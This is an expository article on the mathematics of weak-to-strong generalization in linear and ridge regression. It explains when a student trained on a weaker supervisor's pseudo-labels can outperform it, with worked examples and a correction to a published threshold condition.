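# How differences in regularization let a student outperform its weak supervisor in linear models

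## What is compared when a student learns from a weak supervisor in a linear model?

Weak-to-strong training has two stages. A supervisor model first learns a task from true labels, which may contain noise. It then labels a fresh set of inputs, and a student model learns the task from those labels alone. Many papers call the supervisor the teacher or the weak model, and the student the strong model. The student is sometimes more accurate than the supervisor, and the difference between their errors is the weak-to-strong gain.

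In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned large language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models, and the students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. The training objective rewards only agreement with the supervisor, even where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues note that unlimited data should therefore produce perfect imitation and no gain. This raises the question of why the student does not copy the supervisor's errors.

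Zeinalpour and Najafi observe in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) that most theoretical explanations of how a student outperforms its supervisor give the student something the supervisor lacks, such as more capacity, stronger regularization (a restraint on how closely a model fits its labels) or a shorter training run. In linear models, we can calculate the effect of each.

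### The two stages

A linear model predicts a number from an input x = (x_1, …, x_d) by a weighted sum β·x, and the weights β are its coefficients. Suppose that true labels follow y = β*·x + ε, where β* is the unknown target and ε is random noise with variance σ². Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, write the procedure in three steps:

1. The supervisor's coefficients β_t minimize (1/n_t) Σ (y_i − β·x_i)² + λ_t‖β‖² over n_t noisy examples.
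2. The supervisor labels n_s fresh inputs. Its predictions β_t·x̃_j are the pseudo-labels.
3. The student's coefficients β_s minimize (1/n_s) Σ (β_t·x̃_j − β·x̃_j)² + λ_s‖β‖² over the pseudo-labelled inputs.

The student is not trained on any true labels. The pseudo-labels add no new noise, but any noise the supervisor absorbed from its own sample is now a fixed part of β_t, and the student treats it as signal. This setting differs from much of the work on self-distillation because the student trains on fresh inputs. Moniri and Hassani point out that in that work, the supervisor relabels its own training inputs and the student still has access to the true labels.

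The student and supervisor are compared by excess risk, which is the expected squared error on new inputs beyond the unavoidable label noise, or E[(β·x − β*·x)²]. If a temperature forecast has an average squared error of 5, and 4 of that comes from random thermometer error that no forecast could anticipate, its excess risk is 1. The weak-to-strong gain is the supervisor's excess risk minus the student's. Zeinalpour and Najafi average both risks over every random draw in the procedure, so the student can do worse in a particular run even when the gain is positive. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, instead measure excess risk from the best predictor that a model's own features allow. By that definition, a supervisor with poor features could have an excess risk of zero while missing the target badly, so the gain has to use excess risk measured from the true target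 for both models.

The terms λ_t‖β‖² and λ_s‖β‖² are ridge penalties. Adding one to least squares gives ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients toward zero. With a single input of variance 1 and plenty of data, a coefficient that plain least squares estimates as 2 becomes 1.82 under a penalty of 0.1 and 1 under a penalty of 1. A penalty that is too small leaves too much noise in the coefficients, while one that is too large removes signal. A supervisor is under-regularized when its penalty is below the value that minimizes its own excess risk.

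### Features, spectrum and inductive bias

A linear model can apply a fixed transformation, called a feature map, to the input before taking the weighted sum. For instance, mapping x to the pair (x, x²) lets a linear model fit a parabola. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose bottom layer is random and fixed, so only the top layer is trained. The bottom layer is the feature map, and training the top layer is linear regression.

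The spectrum of the features is the list of their variances along their principal directions. For example, two measurements with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 have two principal directions: their common part, with variance 1.9, and the contrast between them, with variance 0.1. The coefficient on the contrast is hard to estimate because the contrast varies so little. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives formulas in which label noise of variance σ² adds σ²/(n·v) to the variance of the least-squares coefficient in a direction of variance v, where n is the number of training examples. This is nineteen times more for the contrast than for the common part. Excess risk weights each squared coefficient error by v, so the two effects cancel, and with ample data every direction contributes roughly σ²/n of noise to the supervisor's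 risk. The signal in a direction still depends on v, so fitting a direction with little variance and a modest true coefficient can add more error from noise than it removes.

Early stopping, which ends gradient training before the model has fully fitted its labels, limits learning in low-variance directions without a penalty term. Ali and colleagues show that when training starts from zero with very small steps, the coefficient in a direction of variance v reaches the fraction 1 − exp(−tv) of its final value after time t. At t = 1, this fraction is 85% for the common part in the example and under 10% for the contrast, which has lower variance.

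A penalty and a stopping time can both set a model's inductive bias, which is the learning rule's preference among predictors that fit the data about equally well. For example, if the only training example has features (1, 1) and label 2, the coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit it perfectly. The model is overparameterized, meaning it has more coefficients than examples, so the data alone do not determine which solution to use. Ridgeless regression, which is least squares with no penalty, selects the solution with the smallest norm, here (1, 1). If the second feature is multiplied by ten, the smallest-norm solution draws 1.98 of the prediction from the second feature and 0.02 from the first. Rescaling a feature can therefore change which predictor the same rule selects, even though the input contains the same information.

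### Why a linear model can stand in for fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a pretrained network to a task by training only its last layer. The earlier layers then serve as a frozen feature map, and the training is linear regression or its counterpart for classification. The analogy with linear models also extends somewhat beyond last-layer training. Wu and colleagues cite neural tangent kernel theory, in which very wide networks train approximately as linear models over fixed features. They also cite 2023 work by Malladi and colleagues, who found the same approximation useful for fine-tuning language models. Moniri and Hassani justify their linear set-up on similar grounds.

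The linear model leaves out changes in the features themselves, which mattered in the original experiments. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that, with true labels, a linear classifier on frozen activations reached 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations with true labels, accuracy was 78%. Training on the supervisor's flawed labels had thus changed the student's features so that a linear classifier could predict the correct answer more accurately. A model with a fixed feature map cannot reproduce this change. *From Linear to Nonlinear* criticizes most existing theory for covering only abstract frameworks and linear or random-feature models, and analyses a nonlinear convolutional student under a linear supervisor. Linear results are best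 read as describing the part of weak-to-strong training that happens while the features stay fixed.

### The student as a filter

Suppose that supervisor and student share the same features and that the supply of pseudo-labels is unlimited. The average in the student's objective becomes an expectation, and along the principal directions the objective splits into separate terms, one for each direction:

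v(β − β_t)² + λ_s β²

Here v is the variance of the direction and β_t the supervisor's coefficient in it. Setting the derivative to zero gives v(β − β_t) + λ_s β = 0, and so

β_s = [v / (v + λ_s)] · β_t.

The student filters the supervisor's coefficients by multiplying each one by a number between 0 and 1. This number is close to 1 where the variance is large relative to the penalty and close to 0 where it is small. Wu and colleagues similarly describe a "spectral filter" for students that learn by stochastic gradient descent, where the step sizes and the length of training take the place of the penalty.

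With λ_s = 0, the factor is 1 in every direction and the student copies the supervisor exactly. This holds even without unlimited data, because the pseudo-labels are noiseless and d linearly independent inputs are enough to recover all d of the supervisor's coefficients. The student can therefore outperform the supervisor only if something prevents exact imitation.

Interference does not guarantee that the student improves on its supervisor. In an example with two directions of variance 9 and 1, the supervisor has coefficients 1.1 and 0.6, and the student uses λ_s = 1. The filter multiplies these coefficients by 0.9 and 0.5, so the student's are 0.99 and 0.3. With these pseudo-labels and this student, the change in excess risk depends on the true coefficients. If they are 1 and 0, the supervisor's 0.6 is noise, and the filter reduces the excess risk from 0.45 to 0.09. If they are 1 and 0.8,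 the supervisor already underestimates the second coefficient, and the filter raises the excess risk from 0.13 to 0.25.

### When disagreement with the supervisor is an improvement

A short identity covers every case. Write f_t, f_s and f* for the predictions of the supervisor, the student and the true target. Let ⟨f, g⟩ be the expected product E[f(x)g(x)] on new inputs, and let ‖f‖² = ⟨f, f⟩. The supervisor's error splits into two pieces,

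f_t − f* = (f_t − f_s) + (f_s − f*),

and squaring both sides gives

‖f_t − f*‖² = ‖f_t − f_s‖² + 2⟨f_t − f_s, f_s − f*⟩ + ‖f_s − f*‖².

The left side is the supervisor's excess risk and the last term is the student's. Subtracting leaves

gain = ‖f_t − f_s‖² + 2⟨f_t − f_s, f_s − f*⟩.

The first term is the misfit, the amount by which the student disagrees with the labels it trained on. It is never negative. The second, the cross term, can take either sign. For the two-direction example the numbers are:

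| | True coefficients (1, 0) | True coefficients (1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cross term | 0.16 | −0.32 |
| Gain | 0.36 | −0.12 |

The same amount of disagreement accompanies an improvement in one column and a loss in the other. Rearranging the identity shows that the gain is positive exactly when −2⟨f_s − f_t, f_t − f*⟩ exceeds ‖f_s − f_t‖². Disagreement with the supervisor therefore helps only when it points away from the supervisor's errors, and a student that moves in that direction can still do worse than the supervisor if it moves too far.

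Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a condition under which the cross term cannot be negative. The condition is that the student chooses the predictor closest to the supervisor from a convex set that contains the true target. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members, as the set of all linear functions of some features does. Under this condition, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. The proof is geometric. A small step from the student f_s toward the target f* stays inside the set, so it cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor f_t, because f_s is already the closest point. The angle at f_s between the supervisor and the target is therefore at least a right angle, so the cross term is zero or positive.

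If supervisor and student use the same features and the student has no penalty, this theorem holds but guarantees no improvement. The student's set already contains the supervisor's predictor, so the closest point is that predictor itself and the misfit is zero. The theorem can guarantee a gain only when the student's set excludes the supervisor's predictor. Different features can exclude it, and so can a penalty, because a ridge student with unlimited pseudo-labels is also the closest predictor to the supervisor among all those whose coefficients have a squared norm no larger than its own. In the example, that limit is 1.07. The target (1, 0) has squared norm 1, so the guarantee applies, and the gain of 0.36 exceeds the misfit of 0.20. The guarantee does not apply to the target (1, 0.8), whose squared norm of 1.64 is above the limit, and in this case the student does worse than the supervisor.

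Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finitely many pseudo-labels and a target slightly outside the student's set, with error terms that shrink as the sample grows and the target gets closer to the set. To test the relation, they trained linear layers on frozen representations for 100 synthetic tasks and three molecular prediction datasets, and the gain closely tracked the misfit. When they gave the supervisor the better representation instead, the misfit matched the student's loss. A large misfit is therefore evidence of a gain only if there is separate reason to think that the student's set comes close to the truth.

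In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) drop both the convexity assumption and the assumption that the student can express the target. They average over the randomness in training and consider the supervisors that could have led to a given student. If the student's predictions equal the average prediction of those possible supervisors, the cross term vanishes on average and the expected gain equals the expected misfit. Such a student keeps what the possible supervisors have in common, without the quirks of the one that trained it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is hard to check directly because in practice there is usually only one supervisor, so the average can't be computed. As a proxy, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several supervisors on separate portions of the data and combined their predictions.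 On a dataset of Amazon reviews, students trained on the combined labels had lower test loss than students of a single supervisor, mainly because their predictions varied less from run to run.

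## How does a different ridge penalty let the student improve?

Moniri and Hassani isolate the effect of the ridge penalty in their first setting. The supervisor and student are both ridge regressions on the same d features, and they differ only in their penalties and training samples. The features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, so the inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. Each of the target's d coefficients is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so for large d the squared length of the coefficient vector, ‖β*‖², is close to 1.

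With isotropic inputs, the excess risk of a model with coefficients β is the squared distance ‖β − β*‖². A model that always predicts zero therefore has an excess risk of 1, a benchmark for the numbers below.

The sample sizes enter through two ratios, γ_t = d/n_t for the supervisor and γ_s = d/n_s for the student. A ratio above 1 means the model is overparameterized. Moniri and Hassani let d, n_t and n_s grow together while the ratios stay fixed. In that limit, random variation between samples averages out, and both risks converge to fixed numbers. The running example has d = 500 features, n_t = 2000 labelled examples and noise variance σ² = 1, so γ_t = 0.25.

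### Unlimited pseudo-labels

With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student's filter v/(v + λ_s) is the same in every direction here, because every variance v is 1:

β_s = cβ_t, with c = 1/(1 + λ_s).

This student cannot single out the coefficients that contain the most noise. All it can do is shorten the whole vector. Whether that helps depends on two numbers, the supervisor's squared length A = ‖β_t‖² and its overlap with the target B = ⟨β_t, β*⟩. The student's excess risk is

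‖cβ_t − β*‖² = c²A − 2cB + 1,

and the supervisor's is the same expression at c = 1. As a function of c this is a parabola with its lowest point at c = B/A. A parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, so the risk returns to the supervisor's level at c = 2B/A − 1. The student gains for every c between 2B/A − 1 and 1.

A ridge penalty can only produce values of c between 0 and 1, so the student gains only if A is larger than B. Noise in the supervisor's coefficients makes A larger relative to B. In 500 dimensions, a random error vector is almost perpendicular to β*, so adding it to the coefficient vector makes that vector longer while barely changing its overlap with β*. A supervisor that has fit noise therefore has a coefficient vector that is too long for the signal it contains, and the student's penalty shortens it.

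When the supervisor has no penalty and more examples than coefficients, its least-squares fit is unbiased, so B = 1. Its excess risk comes entirely from noise and equals σ²γ_t/(1 − γ_t), which is 0.333 in the running example, so A = 1.333. The best multiplier is c = 0.75, which a student reaches with λ_s = 1/3. Shrinking by this factor reduces the error from noise from 0.333 to 0.188, but it also removes a quarter of each true coefficient, which adds 0.0625 of error. The student's excess risk is therefore 0.25. Any positive penalty below 1 gives some gain, and at λ_s = 1 the error from lost signal exactly offsets the reduction in noise.

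The same calculation works for any unpenalized supervisor with n_t above d. If its excess risk is R, then A = 1 + R and B = 1. The lowest point of the parabola, 1 − B²/A, becomes

R/(1 + R),

and the penalty that reaches it is λ_s = R. The share of the supervisor's excess risk that the student removes is also R/(1 + R), so an accurate supervisor leaves little to gain. At R = 0.05 the best student removes about 5% of the excess risk, and at R = 4 it removes 80%. When n_t is below d the formula no longer holds, because the sample contains no information about some directions and even an unpenalized supervisor misses part of the target.

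The formula applies when the student's penalty is matched to the supervisor's error. As the number of examples falls toward the number of coefficients, γ_t approaches 1 and R grows without limit. A student with the best penalty then approaches an excess risk of 1, the same as predicting zero. A student with a fixed penalty still inherits c²R of noise, which also grows without limit. Moniri and Hassani plot the student's error against γ_t for supervisors with almost no penalty and for several fixed values of λ_s, and the curves peak at γ_t = 1.

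### The supervisor's own penalty

Adding a penalty to the supervisor changes both A and B, whose formulas use two averages from random matrix theory. Every feature has true variance 1, but the variance in a finite sample differs by direction. With four examples per coefficient, the variances along the sample's principal directions range from about 0.25 to 2.25. In the large-sample limit, these variances follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, which depends only on γ.

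In a direction with sample variance s, ridge regression keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares coefficient and discards λ/(s + λ). The two averages are

- m_1, the average of 1/(s + λ) over the Marchenko-Pastur distribution;
- m_2, the average of 1/(s + λ)².

It is easier to read them after multiplying by the penalty. The product λm_1 is the average fraction of a coefficient that the penalty discards, and λ²m_2 is the average of that fraction squared. For the supervisor they are m_{t,1} and m_{t,2}, computed at λ_t and γ_t, and for the student they are m_{s,1} and m_{s,2}, computed at λ_s and γ_s. There is a closed form,

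m_1 = [√((1 + γ + λ)² − 4γ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ),

and m_2 is minus the derivative of m_1 with respect to λ.

In this notation, Moniri and Hassani's Proposition 3 gives the supervisor's limiting excess risk as

λ_t²·m_{t,2} + σ²γ_t·(m_{t,1} − λ_t·m_{t,2}).

The first term is signal that the penalty has removed, and the second is noise that remains. The penalty that best balances them is λ* = σ²γ_t, which grows with the noise and with the number of coefficients per example. This value comes from the analysis of ridge regression with a random target in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015). In the running example, λ* is 0.25 and the supervisor's excess risk falls to 0.236. The paper's separate formula for the optimal total error gives 1.236, which is this excess risk plus the noise variance of 1.

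The condition for a gain follows from the same averages. The overlap B is 1 − λ_t·m_{t,1}, and the difference that matters is

A − B = (σ²γ_t − λ_t)·(m_{t,1} − λ_t·m_{t,2}).

The second factor, the average of s/(s + λ_t)², is always positive, so A − B has the same sign as λ* − λ_t. The supervisor's coefficients are too long exactly when it is under-regularized, and more shrinkage can help only in that case.

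Dividing A − B by B gives a measure of how much too long the coefficients are, and it simplifies to

q = (σ²γ_t − λ_t) / √((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t).

Since B/A = 1/(1 + q), when q is positive, it is also the best penalty for a student with unlimited pseudo-labels. The table shows the running example for four supervisors. The last column assumes unlimited pseudo-labels and a student penalty of zero or more.

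| Supervisor's penalty λ_t | Supervisor's excess risk | q | Best student's excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 (= λ*) | 0.236 | 0 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 0.357 | −0.372 | 0.357 |

In the last two rows, the best student has no penalty and copies the supervisor. The supervisor with λ_t = 1 is over-regularized and has a higher excess risk than the unpenalized supervisor. A student cannot reduce this excess risk because the coefficients are already too small. Multiplying them by 1.59 would reduce it to 0.253, but that would require a negative penalty.

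The first row also shows that correcting an unpenalized supervisor afterwards is not quite as good as penalizing it correctly from the start (0.250 against 0.236). The supervisor's least-squares estimate is noisier in directions where its sample happened to vary little. With sample variances of 0.25 and 2.25, the ideal multipliers in the example are 0.5 and 0.9, which a supervisor with λ_t = 0.25 applies. The student trains on fresh inputs, which carry no information about how much the supervisor's sample varied in each direction, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.75 in both. How much this difference matters in general depends on the features and the target.

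### Why no student beats a supervisor at λ*

With this kind of target, a supervisor at λ* already uses its data as well as possible, so the lack of gain in the third row is not specific to ridge students.

Before the supervisor sees any labels, the target is a draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/d per coefficient. After n_t noisy labels, the probability density of a candidate target β is proportional to

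exp( −Σ(y_i − β·x_i)²/(2σ²) − d‖β‖²/2 ).

The most probable β minimizes Σ(y_i − β·x_i)² + σ²d‖β‖². Dividing by n_t gives the supervisor's training objective with penalty σ²d/n_t, which is λ*. The distribution of β given the data is Gaussian, so its most probable point is also its mean. The optimally penalized supervisor is therefore the posterior mean, the average of all possible targets weighted by their probability given the data. Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026) recall this in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* as the standard reason that ridge regression is optimal under squared error for a Gaussian target of this kind.

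The posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate computed from the same data. Nothing in the student's training adds to those data. Its pseudo-labels are a function of β_t, and its fresh inputs are independent of the target. Whatever the student computes, its error therefore splits into two parts:

E‖β_s − β*‖² = E‖β_t − β*‖² + E‖β_s − β_t‖².

The second part is the expected misfit, so at λ* any disagreement with the supervisor increases the student's error by the full amount of the disagreement. This holds for every student that has no other source of information about the target, regardless of how many coefficients it has or how it is trained. The argument fails for a student whose penalty already favours the target's direction, because the penalty is another source of information about the target.

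Moniri and Hassani also check the case numerically. They set the supervisor's penalty to λ* at each value of γ_t and give the student ten examples per coefficient. The student does not outperform the supervisor at any student penalty they plot.

The argument depends more on the target than on the inputs. Dobriban and Wager prove that the same λ* is optimal for inputs with correlated features and unequal variances, as long as the target's coefficients are independent with equal variance. If the target has a preferred direction, both λ* and the guarantee can change. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2020), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, study targets whose larger coefficients lie in the high-variance directions. They find that a penalty of zero can be optimal for an overparameterized model, even with noisy labels, in which case an unpenalized supervisor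 would not be under-regularized.

Stark and colleagues compare ridge regression with all rules that multiply each principal direction of the sample by a continuous function of its sample variance. In the large-sample limit, ridge regression is the best of these rules only if the target's signal is spread across high- and low-variance directions in the same proportions as the directions themselves. Otherwise, no ridge penalty achieves the lowest risk possible with these rules. A student may then be able to improve on a supervisor that uses the best ridge penalty for its task, and the argument from the posterior mean does not rule out a gain.

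*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the pattern is not confined to isotropic inputs. The paper lets supervisor and student each draw their own random features and compares how quickly their errors fall as the supervisor's sample grows. The student cannot improve the rate if the supervisor is optimally tuned, but with the right penalty and model size it always can if the supervisor is not optimal and noise dominates its error. The student can also improve the rate for some supervisors whose error consists mainly of missing signal. The rule that a student cannot improve on an over-regularized supervisor therefore holds in the setting with shared isotropic features, but not in general.

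### A limited supply of pseudo-labels

With finitely many pseudo-labels, the student's shrinkage is no longer uniform. Its sample has its own uneven variances, so it discards more of the supervisor's coefficients in some directions than in others. The student's fresh inputs are independent of both β_t and β*, however, so the directions it shrinks most are random relative to both. Only the average fraction and the average squared fraction matter. The student's excess risk minus the supervisor's converges to

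λ_s²·m_{s,2}·A − 2λ_s·m_{s,1}·(A − B).

Substituting the expressions for A and B gives Theorem 4 of Moniri and Hassani, in which L_s and L_t are the two models' test errors:

L_s − L_t → (σ²γ_t − λ_t)(m_{t,1} − λ_t·m_{t,2})(λ_s²·m_{s,2} − 2λ_s·m_{s,1}) + λ_s²·m_{s,2}(1 − λ_t·m_{t,1}).

At λ_t = λ* the first product vanishes and the rest is positive, in agreement with the posterior-mean argument. Above λ* both parts are positive. Below λ* the first product is negative, and the outcome depends on which part is larger. Dividing by λ_s·m_{s,1}·A turns this comparison into a simple criterion. The student gains exactly when

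λ_s·m_{s,2}/m_{s,1} < 2q/(1 + q).

The left side depends only on the student and the right side only on the supervisor. The ideal fraction to remove from the supervisor's coefficients is 1 − B/A, or q/(1 + q), so the right side is twice that fraction. The left side is the average squared fraction that the student discards, divided by the average fraction. If the student shrinks all directions equally, this ratio is the fraction discarded, and the criterion reduces to the condition on c from the case of unlimited pseudo-labels. If the shrinkage is uneven, the ratio is larger than the average fraction, so the criterion is harder to meet. The criterion doesn't require the student's penalty to be larger than the supervisor's, or even different from it.

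Theorem 5 applies this comparison to three cases. If λ_t is at or above λ*, the student never gains. If λ_t is below λ* and γ_s is below 1, the student gains for every student penalty between 0 and some limit λ̄. If λ_t is below λ* and γ_s is above 1, the student gains only if a further condition holds and its penalty lies between a lower and an upper limit.

When γ_s is below 1, the student has more pseudo-labels than coefficients. A very small penalty discards very little in any direction, and the ratio on the left of the criterion goes to zero as λ_s does, so any positive q is enough. With the unpenalized supervisor from the running example and 2000 pseudo-labels, the student outperforms the supervisor for penalties up to 0.75, compared with 1 for unlimited pseudo-labels. Its lowest excess risk is about 0.263, at a penalty of about 0.23. This risk is only 0.013 higher than the lowest it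 could reach with unlimited pseudo-labels.

Suppose instead that the student has fewer pseudo-labels than coefficients, say 416 for 500 coefficients. Its inputs then span only 416 directions, and whatever its penalty, it sets the coefficients to zero in the other 84. Moniri and Hassani describe this as a loss of information. With a tiny penalty, the student removes everything in those 84 directions and almost nothing elsewhere, so the average squared fraction equals the average fraction and the ratio is 1. With an enormous penalty, it removes everything in every direction, and the ratio is again 1. Between these extremes, the ratio falls to a minimum of about 0.705, near λ_s = 0.2. If the supervisor's q is small, the student needs a lower ratio than that to improve on the supervisor, and no penalty achieves it.

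The minimum of the ratio translates into a threshold for q. For γ_s above 1, some student penalty gives a gain exactly when

q > 1 / (4γ_s − 1 − 4√(γ_s² − γ_s)).

With 416 pseudo-labels, γ_s is about 1.20, and the student can outperform the supervisor only if q exceeds a threshold of about 0.54. The unpenalized supervisor with σ = 1 has q = 0.33, so even with the least harmful penalty, about 0.04, the student's excess risk is 0.42, compared with the supervisor's 0.33. Doubling the noise standard deviation to σ = 2 raises q to 1.33. The supervisor's excess risk is then 1.33, and the best penalty gives the student an excess risk of about 0.75. With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student's excess risk would fall to 0.57.

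In the noisier case, every positive student penalty helps because the supervisor is worse than a model that always predicts zero. The same is true of any supervisor with q above 1 in this setting, and even discarding some of its coefficients at random improves it. With no penalty, a student with 416 pseudo-labels still reduces the excess risk from 1.33 to 1.28. Zeinalpour and Najafi likewise find that a student can improve on its supervisor when both use the same features and the same unpenalized training rule, and that the number of pseudo-labels governs the gain.

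Between the threshold and 1, the student's penalty has to be large enough to offset the loss from the missing directions. For example, when σ = 2 and the supervisor's penalty is 0.2, q is 0.76. The student then gains for penalties between about 0.01 and 4.1 and loses outside that range.

The threshold rises from 1/3, when the student has almost as many pseudo-labels as coefficients, toward 1 when it has very few. There is no threshold just below γ_s = 1, where the student has slightly more pseudo-labels than coefficients. But such a student can improve on a supervisor with q below 1/3 only by using a tiny penalty, which hardly changes its predictions, so the gain is small.

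### An error in the published condition

The threshold above differs from the one in Moniri and Hassani's Theorem 5. Their inequality (5) is

(λ_t − γ_t·σ²) / √((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t) > 1 / (1 − 4γ_s − 4√(γ_s² − γ_s)).

The left side is −q, so multiplying both sides by −1 gives q < 1/(4γ_s − 1 + 4√(γ_s² − γ_s)). With 416 pseudo-labels, the right side is 0.17. According to the printed condition, the student could improve on a supervisor whose penalty is almost optimal but not on the very noisy one with q = 1.33. Theorem 4 implies the reverse. When q is close to zero, the criterion requires a ratio close to zero, and with 416 pseudo-labels the ratio never falls below 0.705.

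The source of the discrepancy is visible in the proof. To find the student penalties at which the two models tie, Moniri and Hassani solve an equation whose solutions contain the square root of (1 + q)² − 8γ_s·q(1 − q), once their symbol c is replaced by −q. This expression is zero at two values of q,

1/(4γ_s − 1 − 4√(γ_s² − γ_s)) and 1/(4γ_s − 1 + 4√(γ_s² − γ_s)),

and it is negative between them. For 416 pseudo-labels the two values are 0.54 and 0.17. Above 0.54 the solutions are genuine ties. Below 0.17 the formula still produces positive numbers, but they do not satisfy the original equation. They appear because solving it involves squaring a square root. Inequality (5) selects the region below 0.17 when it should select the region above 0.54.

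The version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings has the same inequality (5) as the first preprint. A condition in its appendix has the inequality in the correct direction but omits the factor of 4 in front of the square root. Without that factor, the threshold would be 0.30, which would wrongly predict a gain for the supervisor with σ = 1, whose q is 0.33. The error affects only the condition for γ_s above 1. Theorem 4 is correct, and so is the statement in Theorem 5 that a student with few pseudo-labels needs a penalty within a certain range.

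### Simulations

Moniri and Hassani compare the predictions of Theorem 4 with simulated regressions on a grid of supervisor and student penalties. They use 500 features and 2000 labelled examples and average the results over ten trials. The student has 2000 pseudo-labels in one simulation, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and 416 in the other, with a noise standard deviation of 2. In both, the predicted contours of the error difference closely match the simulated ones, so the limiting formulas are already accurate at this size.

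With 2000 pseudo-labels, the boundary between gain and loss matches the theory. The student is worse than the supervisor at every λ_t above 0.25, which is λ* for these settings. When λ_t is below 0.25, the student is better as long as its own penalty stays under a limit that depends on λ_t.

In the second simulation, the student can improve on the supervisor only with the larger noise. With σ = 1 and 416 pseudo-labels, q is at most 0.33, and the student would do worse than the supervisor across the whole grid. With σ = 2, λ* is 1, but q falls below the threshold of 0.54 once the supervisor's penalty exceeds about 0.33. A student with 416 pseudo-labels therefore cannot improve on a supervisor with a penalty of 0.5, even though that supervisor is under-regularized by half. For some smaller supervisor penalties, the simulated student improves only when its own penalty lies between two positive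 limits, as Theorem 5 predicts.

These results probably do not require Gaussian inputs. Moniri and Hassani expect the limits to depend only on the means and variances of the inputs, as in other high-dimensional ridge problems, and they outline a standard argument but do not carry it out.

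## Can a student with the same inductive bias still improve?

In some linear settings, a student can outperform its supervisor even when both use the same features, penalty and training rule, while in others it can't. The ridge criterion doesn't rule out such a gain, because it doesn't depend on how λ_s compares with λ_t.

### Students that copy the supervisor

A ridgeless student with the supervisor's features copies the supervisor once it has d linearly independent inputs. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that if the inputs are Gaussian and vary in every direction, any d of them are enough with probability 1, so the gain is exactly zero.

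A difference in inductive bias is not sufficient for a gain. The proof holds however the supervisor arrived at β_t, so a student with λ_s = 0 still copies a supervisor with λ_t = 0.1, even though the two regularize differently. Different features do not guarantee a change either. In their second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the supervisor and student separate random linear features of the same d-dimensional input. If the student has more than d features and more than d pseudo-labels, it can represent the supervisor's predictor and has enough labels to determine it, so it copies the supervisor again.

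### Supervisors that already make the best use of their features

A student can also fail to gain because the supervisor leaves nothing to correct. Suppose that the supervisor f_t is the best predictor its features allow, as it would be after unpenalized training on unlimited true labels, and that the student f_s is some other linear function of the same features. Let g be any linear function of these features. Moving the supervisor a small distance ε along g changes its excess risk to

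‖f_t + εg − f*‖² = ‖f_t − f*‖² + 2ε⟨f_t − f*, g⟩ + ε²‖g‖².

For small ε the middle term outweighs the last one, and its sign depends on the sign of ε. If it were not zero, a small step in one direction or the other would reduce the risk, which is impossible for the best predictor. The supervisor's error f_t − f* is therefore orthogonal to every g. Choosing g = f_s − f_t and ε = 1 gives Pythagoras' theorem:

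‖f_s − f*‖² = ‖f_t − f*‖² + ‖f_s − f_t‖².

The student's excess risk is the supervisor's excess risk plus the mean squared difference between their predictions. For example, let the target be x_1 + x_2, with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, and let both models use only x_1. The supervisor predicts x_1 and has an excess risk of 1, all of it from the missing x_2. A student with unlimited pseudo-labels and λ_s = 1/9 predicts 0.9x_1, so its excess risk is 1 + 0.1² = 1.01.

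The squared disagreement cannot be negative, whatever the penalty, stopping time or number of pseudo-labels. A student can improve on such a supervisor only if it has features of its own, which is why Medvedev and colleagues give the student its own features in their random-feature models.

The posterior-mean argument gave an equation of the same form for a supervisor at λ* with limited, noisy data. That equation holds on average over possible targets, while the one here holds for every target but requires a supervisor with no estimation error.

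### Equal penalties

When neither condition applies, two identical ridge regressions can produce a gain. The reason is that ridge regression is not idempotent, meaning that applying it to its own output changes the output again. With ample data, one fit multiplies the coefficient in a direction of variance v by v/(v + λ). A second fit with the same penalty multiplies it by the same factor, and the two together keep

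[v/(v + λ)]² = v/(v + λ′), with λ′ = 2λ + λ²/v.

The student therefore has about as much shrinkage as a single model whose penalty is slightly more than twice the supervisor's. If the supervisor's penalty was less than half the optimal value, the added shrinkage brings the combined shrinkage closer to the optimum.

The running example, with σ = 1 and 2000 pseudo-labels, shows the effect at finite sample sizes. The supervisor's optimal penalty is 0.25. The excess risks below come from evaluating Proposition 3 and Theorem 4 of Moniri and Hassani at λ_s = λ_t. The paper does not tabulate these cases.

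| Penalty of both models | Supervisor's excess risk | Student's excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.287 | 0.265 |
| 0.1 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.263 |

In the middle row, both models have the same penalty and number of examples, so the averages m_1 and m_2 are 1.138 and 1.612 for both. The two terms of Theorem 4 are then −0.031 and 0.014, which add up to a change in excess risk of about −0.017. The student therefore improves on its supervisor, even though they also share the same features and training rule.

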